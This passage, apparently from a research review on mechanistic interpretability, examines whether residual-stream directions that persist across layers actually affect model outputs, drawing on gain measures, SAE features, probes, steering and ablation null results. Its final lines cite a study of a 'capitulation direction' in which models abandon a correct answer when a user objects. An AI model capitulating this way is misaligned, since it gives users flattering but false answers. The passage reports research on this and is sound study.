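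Deleting a layer is more informative about a direction $u$ when combined with ablating $u$. A researcher can remove $u$ just before layer $\ell$, once with the layer in place and once with it deleted, and compare the effects on the output. If removing $u$ changes the output much less when the layer is absent, the layer probably accounts for part of the direction's effect, although other components may compensate for either removal. The comparison works best when deleting the layer leaves most of the model's behaviour intact. If the deletion alone ruins the output, also removing $u$ may change nothing, whether or not the layer uses $u$.

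## Which directions later layers read

A direction affects the output only if a later MLP, a later attention head or the unembedding responds to it. Researchers can estimate that response without measuring how many layers the direction persists through. In the earlier 12-layer toy network, ranking directions by this response would put $v$ above $u$, the reverse of their order by stability.

### Gain

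Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how strongly the next MLP responds to a unit direction $v$. They feed the MLP $v$ alone and compare the length of its output with the median length for random directions $r$:

$$g_\ell(v) = \frac{\|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\|}{\operatorname{median}_r \|\text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(r)\|}$$

A gain of 1 means that the MLP responds to $v$ no more than to a typical random direction.

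J-lens vectors are the directions that on average most increase the model's tendency to say a particular token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain of 2,000 of these vectors was close to 1 in the first third of the network, rose to about 10 in the middle block, and fell again in the final layers. By comparison, the directions along which single neurons in the preceding MLP write had a gain near 1 at every depth. These neuron directions persist through carry-over, but the next MLP responds to them almost as it does to noise.

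Some of the J-lens vectors' advantage comes from their construction, because the derivatives used to compute them include the next MLP's response. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on SAE decoder directions, which they ranked by how sharply the J-lens output for each one concentrated on a few tokens. The top 1% had the highest gain, while the gain for the bottom half stayed near 1. This check is only partly independent because the ranking also used the J-lens.

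Gain is an approximation, as the paper acknowledges, because a real MLP never receives $v$ by itself. If $v$ lies along $w_{\text{in}}$ and is perpendicular to $w_{\text{gate}}$ in one of the gated neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied, then with $v$ as the only input, the gate stays closed and the neuron outputs nothing. On real text where the gating direction is present, the same neuron responds in proportion to $v$. A better estimate would start from real activations $h$ and average $\|\text{MLP}(h + \epsilon v) - \text{MLP}(h)\|/\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$. This would still leave out attention and all the layers after the next one, and later layers may not read even a large response.

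For attention heads, the corresponding quantity is the length of $W_{OV}v$, where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what a head copies between positions. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of middle-block heads that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully, then switched them off. At the worst-affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, against 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. They also inserted a concept into the activations for a prompt and asked the model what it detected. Switching off the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, against 2% for random heads. Selecting heads by their weights therefore identified heads that mattered much more for reporting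 an inserted concept than for predicting ordinary text.

A single gain figure also does not show how a feature's effect differs between contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same SAE feature from many contexts at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features pushed the logits in the same direction across contexts. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects limited to a few directions, while features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects.

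A copying feature should have scattered effects, because the word it copies differs each time. Its gain could be high in every context while its average response is close to zero, because gain measures only the length of each response. The feature could then fail a test of whether its effect is the same at several depths, even though it does the same job throughout.

### Splitting a concept vector

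If later layers read only some directions, a concept's vector may contain a part they use and a part they mostly don't. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts to get the concept's vector. They then split this vector into a lens-aligned part, approximated by a non-negative combination of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The lens-aligned part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

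They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the category that had not been among its ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the five most likely answers.

| Direction of the swap | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vectors | 59% |
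| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

All the swaps were the same size, which favours the lens-aligned part because the remainder is almost four times as long in the original concept vector. But when the researchers inserted each part into a prompt and asked the model what it detected, the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

The remainder's small effect also seems to depend on the lens directions. Its success rate fell to zero when the swaps were repeated with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their original values at every layer and position. Later layers had evidently been converting a little of the remainder into the lens-aligned form.

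This has an awkward consequence for anyone who tracks a concept by its whole vector. Suppose the lens-aligned part $a$ holds 6.5% of the squared length at each of two layers, the remainder $b$ holds the rest, and neither part overlaps with the other across layers. Then

$$\cos(\text{whole}) \approx 0.065\,\cos(a_1, a_2) + 0.935\,\cos(b_1, b_2).$$

The cosine of the whole vector depends almost entirely on the remainder, which had little effect in this experiment. The cosine would still be about 0.94 if the remainder carried over perfectly and the lens-aligned part turned by 90 degrees, but it would be about 0.07 if the lens-aligned part stayed the same and the remainder turned by 90 degrees.

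That experiment tested verbal report, though, and the J-lens is derived from effects on what the model says, so the remainder could serve other purposes. The remainder had a larger effect in a second experiment, which used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. This time the researchers estimated each intermediate concept from prompts that implied it in different ways, and the lens-aligned part held about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The success rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

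The model does other tasks without using the J-lens vectors. When it continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had access to the width in both cases, but it must have used some other representation for the line breaks.

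In a larger test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but sentiment classification and multiple-choice exams were essentially unaffected. A direction outside the J-lens vectors may therefore have no effect on one task but be necessary for another.

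### Downstream connections and steering

Researchers can also test how later layers respond to individual features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that fire on the word "green" and favour green-related output tokens. Both were active when a model read "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

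The two features connect to different later features. Anthropic ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how the connected features fire together on real text, so a strong connection between features that never fire together ranks low. The feature that had an effect on the first prompt connects to later features for colour names in several languages, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, so the first prompt alone was not enough to show that it was inert.

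To test the idea more widely, the team collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature had an effect on a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct one as (rank − 1)/(number of candidates − 1), so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
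|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the best score corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1, while guessing would give 2.5, so downstream connections helped modestly. The groups consisted of features that looked alike by the standard descriptions, which put those descriptions at a disadvantage. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which can leave out intermediate steps, so some of the connections may be missing or misleading. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and ten groups are too few to estimate the size of the advantage.

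### Counting the directions that matter

Gain describes one direction and one layer. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, ask how many directions at a layer affect the final output at all. Let $J_\ell(x) = \partial y / \partial h_\ell$ be the matrix of responses of the logits $y$ to small changes in the stream on input $x$, and let

$$\Sigma_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[J_\ell(x)^\top J_\ell(x)\right].$$

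For a unit direction $v$, the number $v^\top \Sigma_\ell\, v$ is the average squared change in the logits per unit of $v$. It works like a gain for the rest of the network. Because it squares the effects before averaging, effects of opposite sign can't cancel as they can in the J-lens.

The *causal dimensionality* is the effective number of directions that share this influence:

$$\kappa = \exp\left(-\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i\right)$$

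Here the $\bar\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\ell$, scaled to sum to 1. Two equally influential directions give $\kappa = 2$. If one has 90% of the influence and the other 10%, $\kappa$ is about 1.4.

Calculating $\Sigma_\ell$ directly would take too much compute, so Sarkar and Deka counted SAE features instead. They scored each feature by its strength multiplied by the gradient of a measure of change in the output, averaged over 200 texts. They called a feature causally active if it scored above a fixed threshold, set so that 2% of features in the smallest SAE would pass.

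| SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Smallest | Largest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | 64× |
| Features that fire | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6× |
| Causally active features | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35× (95% interval 3.86–4.91) |

The share of firing features above the threshold fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Widening a dictionary evidently adds many more features that describe the activations than features with a sizeable effect, so the prior probability that any given feature is causal is lower.

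But the fall overstates how many new features are inert. If a feature scoring three times the threshold splits into four equal parts in a wider SAE, each part scores 0.75 times the threshold, so none of them counts, although together they do what the original did. Sarkar and Deka suspect that this kind of splitting explains why the count dipped at an intermediate width. The count also depends heavily on other aspects of the SAE, since replacing the trained encoder with a random projection raised it more than ninefold.

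Their estimate of $\kappa$ is about 1,990 out of a possible 2,304, which seems to suggest the opposite of a small causal core. It would mean that most directions at layer 12 have some effect on the output and that a perfectly inert direction like $u$ is rare. However, the estimate comes from a curve fitted to four SAE widths, with a 95% interval of 545 to 5,130, and a different measure of concentration gave about 280. The data are consistent with a network in which nearly every direction has some influence and a small minority have much of it.

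Which features count as influential also depends on the intervention. The gradient score correlated at 0.84 with the effect of patching in values from another text, at 0.36 with the effect of setting a feature to zero, and at 0.19 with the effect of setting it to its average. The last correlation was not distinguishable from zero.

The score a feature needed to reach the top 2% was 20 times lower at layer 23 than at layer 1. A researcher who used one threshold to compare features across layers would conclude that a persistent feature had stopped being causal partway through the network, even if its rank within each layer never changed.

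### Firing, selectivity and alignment

Researchers often choose which features to study using properties that are easier to measure than the responses of later layers, such as how reliably a feature fires, how selective it is, or how well its direction matches a probe. If these properties predicted a feature's effects, researchers would have less need to look at later layers.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested the first two on GPT-2 Small. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In an SAE at layer 9, ten features each fired far more when a particular name was the recipient than when it was the giver. All ten fired on every variation of the prompt that changed the place, object, word order or second name. This is stability across inputs, not layers, but researchers cite it for the same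 purpose.

Removing a single feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by between 0.30 and 1.16 logits. Removing fifteen such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The features had real but partial effects. All ten features were perfectly reliable, so reliability couldn't predict which ones would have larger effects.

Selectivity correlated negatively with causal effect, at −0.56. Munigety concludes that ranking features by selectivity may promote the wrong ones. But the correlation is based on only ten features, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. The negative sign also depends on three features, for the names Sid, Eve and Adam, with selectivity ratios of 80 to 322. Among the other seven, whose ratios lie between 5 and 19, the correlation is about +0.49. A ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero, so the extreme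 values mostly reflect features that barely activate when the name is the giver. The results do show that a very high ratio doesn't guarantee a large effect.

The result was clearer with prompts reworded to the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The features kept firing at nearly their usual strength, but the rest of the network relied on them less. The average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42, and for the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model's overall preference for the right name dropped by only 14%, and the attention head most responsible for the answer contributed about as much as before.

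Alignment with a probe did little better in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which studied a truth-related direction in Gemma-2-9B. To find which SAE features carried the direction's effect on the model's true-or-false answers, the paper ranked features by the overlap between decoder direction and probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's true–false margin $M$ with respect to the feature's strength $f_i$. The two top-16 lists had only two features in common, though even that is far above chance.

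As the first section mentioned, removing sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12.1% of answers, against 6.8% for sixteen chosen by alignment alone. The 12.1% is about two-thirds of the whole direction's effect. A second comparison included more ways of choosing the sixteen:

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
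| Contribution to the probe's score (alignment and strength) | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the pattern. Removing the features chosen by alignment alone had half the effect on behaviour of removing those chosen by alignment and gradient, even though it took away more of the stream's length (13.9% against 5.7%).

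The poor result for gradients alone is a warning about gain as well. To a first approximation, removing feature $i$ changes the margin by

$$\Delta M \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}.$$

Gradients and gains measure how the network would respond to a direction, so they can rank a direction highly even if real text almost never activates it. An indicator of causal role must also include the feature's typical strength, as Sarkar and Deka's score does. For example, a feature with a gradient of 5 and a typical strength of 0.1 changes the margin by 0.5, while one with a gradient of 0.3 and a strength of 10 changes it by 3.

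The researchers selected the best set in the table by alignment and strength, without using any information about later layers. This is less of a success for a correlational sign than it appears, because they began with a direction they had already shown to be causal. The features that made up most of its value were therefore likely to carry its effect. The same method would produce an equally clear list if applied to an inert direction.

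A dictionary entry can point in nearly the same direction as a true feature and still have no causal effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features were known, and found 22 features that matched a dictionary entry with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched entries never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the number was 17.

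Some of these failures arose because the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE entry fired for one and stayed silent for the other, though both cosines were close to 1 in magnitude. Steering with the silent entry still worked. In GPT-2 Small, 1 of 7 matched entries was inert in the same sense. These results concern the SAE's entries, and the network may well use a feature that its entry fails to detect.

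*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that cosine similarity barely predicts whether a steering vector will work. This similarity is between vectors for the same task from differently worded prompts at the same layer. It isn't measured between layers, so the result isn't evidence about whether stability across depth predicts an effect.

Cosine similarity can be a weak predictor of how well a vector steers a model. Across 12 tasks, six models and 4,032 pairs of prompt templates, the task alone explained 40–59% of the variance in how well a vector from one template steered the model on another. Adding the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.80, steering ranged from complete failure to complete success.

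Nadaf also reports that steering often succeeded where the logit lens didn't show the answer at any layer. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the answer was in the lens's top ten at most 6% of the time. Scoring may account for part of this gap. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens was scored only on the next token. Even after steering, the lens showed the answer at most 8% of the time, and at the last layer the lens is the model's own next-token prediction.

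### Stability and effect in the same features

No study seems to have measured both cross-layer stability and effect on the model's output for the same features. Cho and colleagues come closest in their work on features that respond to a single word. In GPT-2 Small, these features persisted more strongly across layers than others, with an average standardised score of 10.7 against 4.0. In a separate experiment covering several models, removing such features significantly lowered the logit for the word they respond to in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE.

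Both results describe the class as a whole, and the researchers identified its members differently for each. They used the words that activated a feature most when measuring persistence, and the feature's alignment with a word's embedding when testing ablation. Even if a class is more persistent than average and its features have an effect on average, the most persistent features within it could have the least effect. Most of the effects were also small. In a pooled sample of 26,594 features from six models, removing a feature changed the word's logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, but only 13% of ordinary-noun features, which made up half the sample.

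Carry-over alone could produce some of these effects. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a feature aligned with a word's embedding also points along that word's output direction. Removing the feature therefore lowers the word's logit even if no layer in between reads it. Cho and colleagues find that late deletions change the output directly, while early deletions mainly disrupt the layers that follow, which carry-over alone doesn't explain.

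In the ablations described earlier, Balcells and colleagues tested individual pairs of features, but they measured the effect on the matching feature in a later layer, not on the output.

A direct test would take a large random sample of features at one layer and measure how many layers each feature's vector persists for, how strong the feature is on real text, and how much removing it changes the output. A strong feature stays above an SAE's threshold for more layers, and removing it takes more out of the residual stream, so persistence and effect could be correlated even if later layers read every feature equally. The test should therefore compare features of similar strength. Detecting a correlation as small as 0.1 would require about 780 independent features, a small fraction of the 16,384 in a typical SAE.

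## Persistent directions with no measured effect, and how far to trust the null results

If features can survive many layers without the network using them, researchers should sometimes find a persistent direction that they can remove without consequence. Several studies report something close to this, but most show only that a property stays readable across layers, not that the same vector persists. An experiment can also miss an effect that exists.

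### Readable bracket structure with little effect

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket. The models had two layers, with one attention head in each, and a residual stream of up to 64 dimensions. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, the "top of the stack".

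The researchers asked whether the models also use two other properties. *Depth* is the number of brackets currently open, and *distance* is how far apart two tokens are in the tree that the nested pairs form. Linear probes on the final residual stream recovered both to some extent. In the main 64-dimensional model, the probe estimates correlated at 0.67 with true depth but only 0.35 with true distance. In four models trained on harder versions of the task, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance.

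Removing the depth direction from the harder models caused no loss of accuracy. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed subspaces of increasing size from the main model and compared them with random subspaces of the same size:

| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
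| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing 8 of 64 dimensions at random takes away, on average, an eighth of the squared length of any vector in the stream, including those the output depends on. The small distance subspaces seem to overlap little with those vectors. At 16 dimensions the loss had a standard deviation of 0.447, so it must have been near zero in some runs and very large in others.

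Attention mattered far more. When Sharma and colleagues stopped a closing position from attending to its matching opening bracket, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. They conclude that the models depend on this link more than on the directions that probes can read.

The study concerns only readability. The models have two layers, and the probes read the output of the second, so the results give no information about persistence across depth.

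The null result for depth is also limited by the accuracy measure, which tests whether the model closes a distant pair with the right type of bracket. The right type depends on which bracket is open, not on how many are. Depth matters elsewhere in the task, because a sequence can't close a bracket when none is open and must close one at the maximum depth. A model could use depth for those decisions, and this measure wouldn't detect it.

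The ablation may also have come too late to interfere with the search for the matching bracket. The probes read the stream after the second layer's attention had already found that bracket, and the ablation may have taken place at the same point. The researchers tested the search separately by translating the probe's directions into the attention layer's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, and removing them there. The share of attention going to the correct bracket, normally at least 0.98, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that attention probably uses this geometry. A comparison with random subspaces would strengthen the inference, given how much damage random removals did in the stream.

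### Readable at every layer, causal at a few

At all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images, a probe perfectly distinguished prompts that describe a route from prompts that contain Boolean expressions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* attributes this score to vocabulary, since one task uses words such as "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "and". The probe therefore detected the type of task at every layer, not the spatial information that the study set out to remove.

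The intervention used a single vector, the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the route questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on the Boolean questions by 5.6. The loss on route questions was at most 6 points at layers 0 to 4 and about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, and there was no loss at layer 20. A probe restricted to the same vector distinguished the two tasks with average accuracies of 0.94 at layers 0 to 6, 0.98 at layers 7 to 15 and 0.68 at later layers.

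This is the closest case here to a fixed vector that stays readable while its effect changes. But random directions separated the tasks almost as well in the early and middle layers, so the vector was not unusually readable there. By layer 20, texts also varied less along it than along a random direction. Removing it at that point removed almost nothing, so we would expect a null result whether or not later layers could have used it.

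The size of the drop at layer 5 also needs careful interpretation. The route task asks whether a path returns to its start, so a model with no spatial information could get about half the answers right by guessing. Chameleon's accuracy fell from 42% to about 14% after the intervention, well below what guessing could achieve. The removal probably also interfered with the model's ability to give a valid answer, although this interference was much greater on this task than on the other.

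Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. They found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what affected the model's answer. The model has a token for each image patch and a class token, which it uses for its answer. The researchers took pairs of images that differed by one or more shapes, copied a whole token from one run into the other at each layer, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained probes to read the total count from each kind of token.

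In the final layers, probes read the count from the shapes' patch tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect on the answer. This null result is easy to believe because the answer comes from the class token, and patch tokens cannot affect the output after the last attention layer.

In the middle layers, by contrast, copying a token could change the answer even though probes read the count from such tokens poorly. When one image contained shapes A and B and another only A, copying A's token from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the token evidently carried some information about the whole image. The probes may have had too little data, since the dataset contained only 1,000 images for ten possible counts. The information was also imprecise, since copying the shared shape's token from an image with three shapes into an image with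 one raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

Probes could read the count from the class token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, and it stayed readable after that, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Because the experiment copied whole tokens, it doesn't show whether any particular vector persisted.

### Steering during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared reading and steering in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Xun trained a probe for each of four task families at one chosen place in the network. The probes were almost perfect from the earliest checkpoint, step 1,000. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and measured the change in the margin by which the model preferred the designated answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect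 was within two standard deviations of the effects of random directions.

This study varies training time, not depth, so it doesn't test whether persistence across layers is a sign of use. Many of its null results are also unsurprising. At step 1,000, most of the models with published scores did only slightly better than guessing, so they may not yet have had any computation that could use the property.

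Four of the five exceptions were negative and came in the first 2,000 steps, which Xun interprets as steering that backfires early in training. But five exceptions is not far from what chance would produce. If all 48 effects were noise, about two would fall outside the limits on average, and five or more would about 7% of the time.

To judge whether a direction has a causal role on ordinary inputs, we need to compare the edit with the direction's own strength on real text. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, that strength rose from 0.038 early in training to 2.16 at the end, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the natural strength at first and a little under half of it by the end. For this purpose, natural strength is a better comparison than the larger steering additions in the 70-billion-parameter model studied in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which had lengths of 3 to 12 in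 a stream with a typical length of about 12.

Xun reports an effect at the final checkpoint of 0.108% of the natural strength, or about 0.002 logits. If the model's response is linear, an edit of natural size would change the margin by about 0.005 logits. Random edits of length 1 typically changed it by 0.033 in that model, so a larger but still realistic edit would probably not have revealed an effect. Xun also reports flat responses at other, unspecified strengths.

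The edit always has a length of 1, so its effect as a share of the direction's natural strength falls whenever that strength grows, even if later layers respond exactly as before. The drop in this ratio during training therefore doesn't establish Xun's conclusion that the network increasingly ignores the direction.

### What refitted probes recover

A null result is strong evidence against a causal role only if the experiment would probably have detected one. Suppose again that 30% of the directions a method finds are causal, and that inert directions give a null result 95% of the time. If the experiment misses one causal direction in ten, a null result lowers the probability that a direction is causal from 30% to about 4%. If it misses eight in ten, the probability falls only to about 27%.

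*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to think the usual ablation misses many causal effects. Researchers often remove a probe's direction and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the model doesn't need the property. That conclusion follows only if the ablation removed the property. To check, Jiang trained a new probe on the ablated activations of small networks that each tracked a running quantity, such as parity (whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even). In 58 of the 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

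Jiang explains this with a stream of two coordinates that holds the same property twice:

$$h = (y, y).$$

Suppose the original probe reads only the first coordinate. Ablating its direction gives $(0, y)$, and the original probe fails, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second coordinate without any loss. If the rest of the network uses the second coordinate, the output doesn't change and the property looks inert. If it uses the first, the output changes, but this shows only that the network depends on that copy. The experiment hasn't tested whether the network can work without $y$ in either case, because $y$ is still there.

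*Iterative nullspace projection* is a method for removing the property more thoroughly. The researcher fits a probe, projects out its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. If the collected directions form the columns of a matrix $W$ and are perpendicular unit vectors, the final ablation is

$$h \leftarrow h - WW^\top h.$$

In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes one copy and the second round removes the other. Jiang then removed the whole subspace from each network and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Damage is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses, so if chance is 50%, a fall from 90% to 70% is a loss of 0.5.

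The results reversed the earlier nulls. On parity and a similar six-way task, removing one direction had lowered the small networks' performance by at most about 0.05. Removing the subspace lowered it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.04. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the second of which has a residual stream but no attention. Removing the subspace lowered their performance by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces.

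The erasure in the pretrained models was partial. Jiang allowed the removal of up to 256 of 768 directions, and probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. A complete erasure might do more damage. But removing 256 directions chosen for their predictive value may also remove other information the model needs, and random subspaces of the same dimension probably capture less of the residual stream's variance.

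In the small networks, the tested layer was usually the last of four, and the property was the answer the network had to output. The output there is close to a linear readout of the property, so erasing all linear information about the property was almost certain to ruin the output. These results show that ablating a single direction can badly miss a property the model uses, but not that most readable properties in the middle layers of a language model would matter.

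One small Mamba model is an exception. Erasing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, almost exactly chance, without hurting the model's performance. The model still output the correct parity, so the information must have remained in a nonlinear form that the rest of the network could use, even though the usual reasoning would treat this as a clean null result.

### How far the objection reaches

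Refitting matters less when researchers remove a difference of means. Let $\Delta$ be that difference, and let $u = \Delta / \|\Delta\|$. After ablating $u$, the difference between the averages is

$$\Delta - (u \cdot \Delta)\,u = 0,$$

so any linear score now has the same average in both classes. In Jiang's example this difference points along $(1,1)$, and ablating it removes both copies at once. A linear probe could still exploit differences in spread or shape, and nonlinear information would survive, but simple duplication within one activation can't defeat this method.

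Xun's probes and those in the bracket study don't have this protection. Standardising each coordinate before fitting a probe creates a further problem, because the resulting direction can favour coordinates that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba model, Jiang found that the probe's direction for parity held no more variation than a random one, so removing it could not have tested anything. The strength of 0.038 that Xun measured early in training may reflect the same problem.

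Sharma and colleagues don't report refitting probes after ablation, so they haven't shown that the ablations removed the information about depth or distance. Their results also suggest that ablating a probe's direction can miss information the model needs. A probe on the final stream identified the bracket type at the top of the stack perfectly. The output layer needs this information to choose the right closing bracket and can get it only from the stream. But ablating the probe's direction did far less damage than blocking the attention link.

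The researchers take this as a sign that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention and not in its residual stream. A simpler explanation is that the ablation left much of the information behind, since a linear representation of 20 bracket types can need as many as 19 dimensions. If the method fails for a property the model must be using, its null results for depth and distance are weak evidence. This problem doesn't affect the attention result, which doesn't rely on removing a direction.

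Jiang's experiments on brackets don't settle the matter either. Removing 32 of 128 directions for bracket depth lowered a small transformer's accuracy by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. But that model had to represent depth because its task was to report it, whereas Sharma and colleagues' models had to predict brackets.

### Other copies and later repair

A feature can have copies at other tokens, which a new probe at the same token won't find. Suppose a network gives the right answer if either of two tokens contains the necessary information. Removing the information from either token alone changes nothing, but removing it from both ruins the answer. Testing the tokens one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

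One of the models that Sharma and colleagues trained on subject–verb agreement behaved this way. In three of the four training runs, blocking the verb's attention to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The remaining model also carried information about the subject through its first layer, so blocking the second layer alone was not enough, but blocking both made its accuracy collapse.

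Redundancy also led *Many Are My Names* to prefer steering. In that study of a model's assistant persona and other characters, removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour already linked to it. An SAE can split one feature among several entries, and a model can read the same information from several tokens.

After an ablation removes a property, later layers can also restore it using information from another token. A new probe at the ablated layer may fail to detect the property even though it returns a few layers later, so researchers should repeat the refit check at later layers.

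This may explain why the class token in the counting model seemed inert in the middle layers. Huang and Chang replaced that token but left the image's patch tokens in place, so attention could still bring the original count into the class token afterwards and override the replacement. The null result shows that the copied information didn't determine the final answer, but the class token's contents may still have been useful at that depth.

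The derailing experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, described earlier, prevented such repair by removing the direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. A derailed response asks a clarifying question instead of answering. The study estimated the direction as a difference of means from half of the prompts, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The counts with nothing removed show how much of the behaviour depended on the direction:

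| Direction removed | Derailed responses, first test (of 50) | Derailed responses, second test (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| Derailing direction | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 |

The two estimated directions had a cosine of 0.82, so the result didn't depend on one sample. Probes also predicted derailing with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The property therefore stays readable for half the network, and its direction does have an effect. Part of the probes' accuracy probably came from the ambiguity of the prompts, because a similar probe reached 0.72 in a much smaller model that had not written the responses.

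### Badly estimated directions and weak tests

A researcher can also get a null result by testing the wrong vector. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* at first found that the direction between text and images had no selective effect in Chameleon-30B, the larger version of the model above, in any of 19 combinations of layer range and strength. It had estimated that direction from the embedding table or from artificial sequences of image tokens. It then estimated the direction again from real images processed by the model's own tokenizer, and the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with an earlier estimate. Removing this new direction in a middle block of layers lowered accuracy on the route questions by 33.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the Boolean questions.

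Steering also produces false nulls. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing a direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, but amplifying the direction or adding more of it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, possibly because the model was already using the signal about as well as it could. A researcher who had only steered would have wrongly concluded that the direction had no effect. Xun's results could have the same problem, since those experiments added the probe's direction but never removed it.

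Even a well-chosen intervention can be too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They estimated it from differences of means and removed it at every layer in three models. The changes in how often the models switched to a wrong answer were:

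| Model | Probe test | Change in switching (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passed clearly | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
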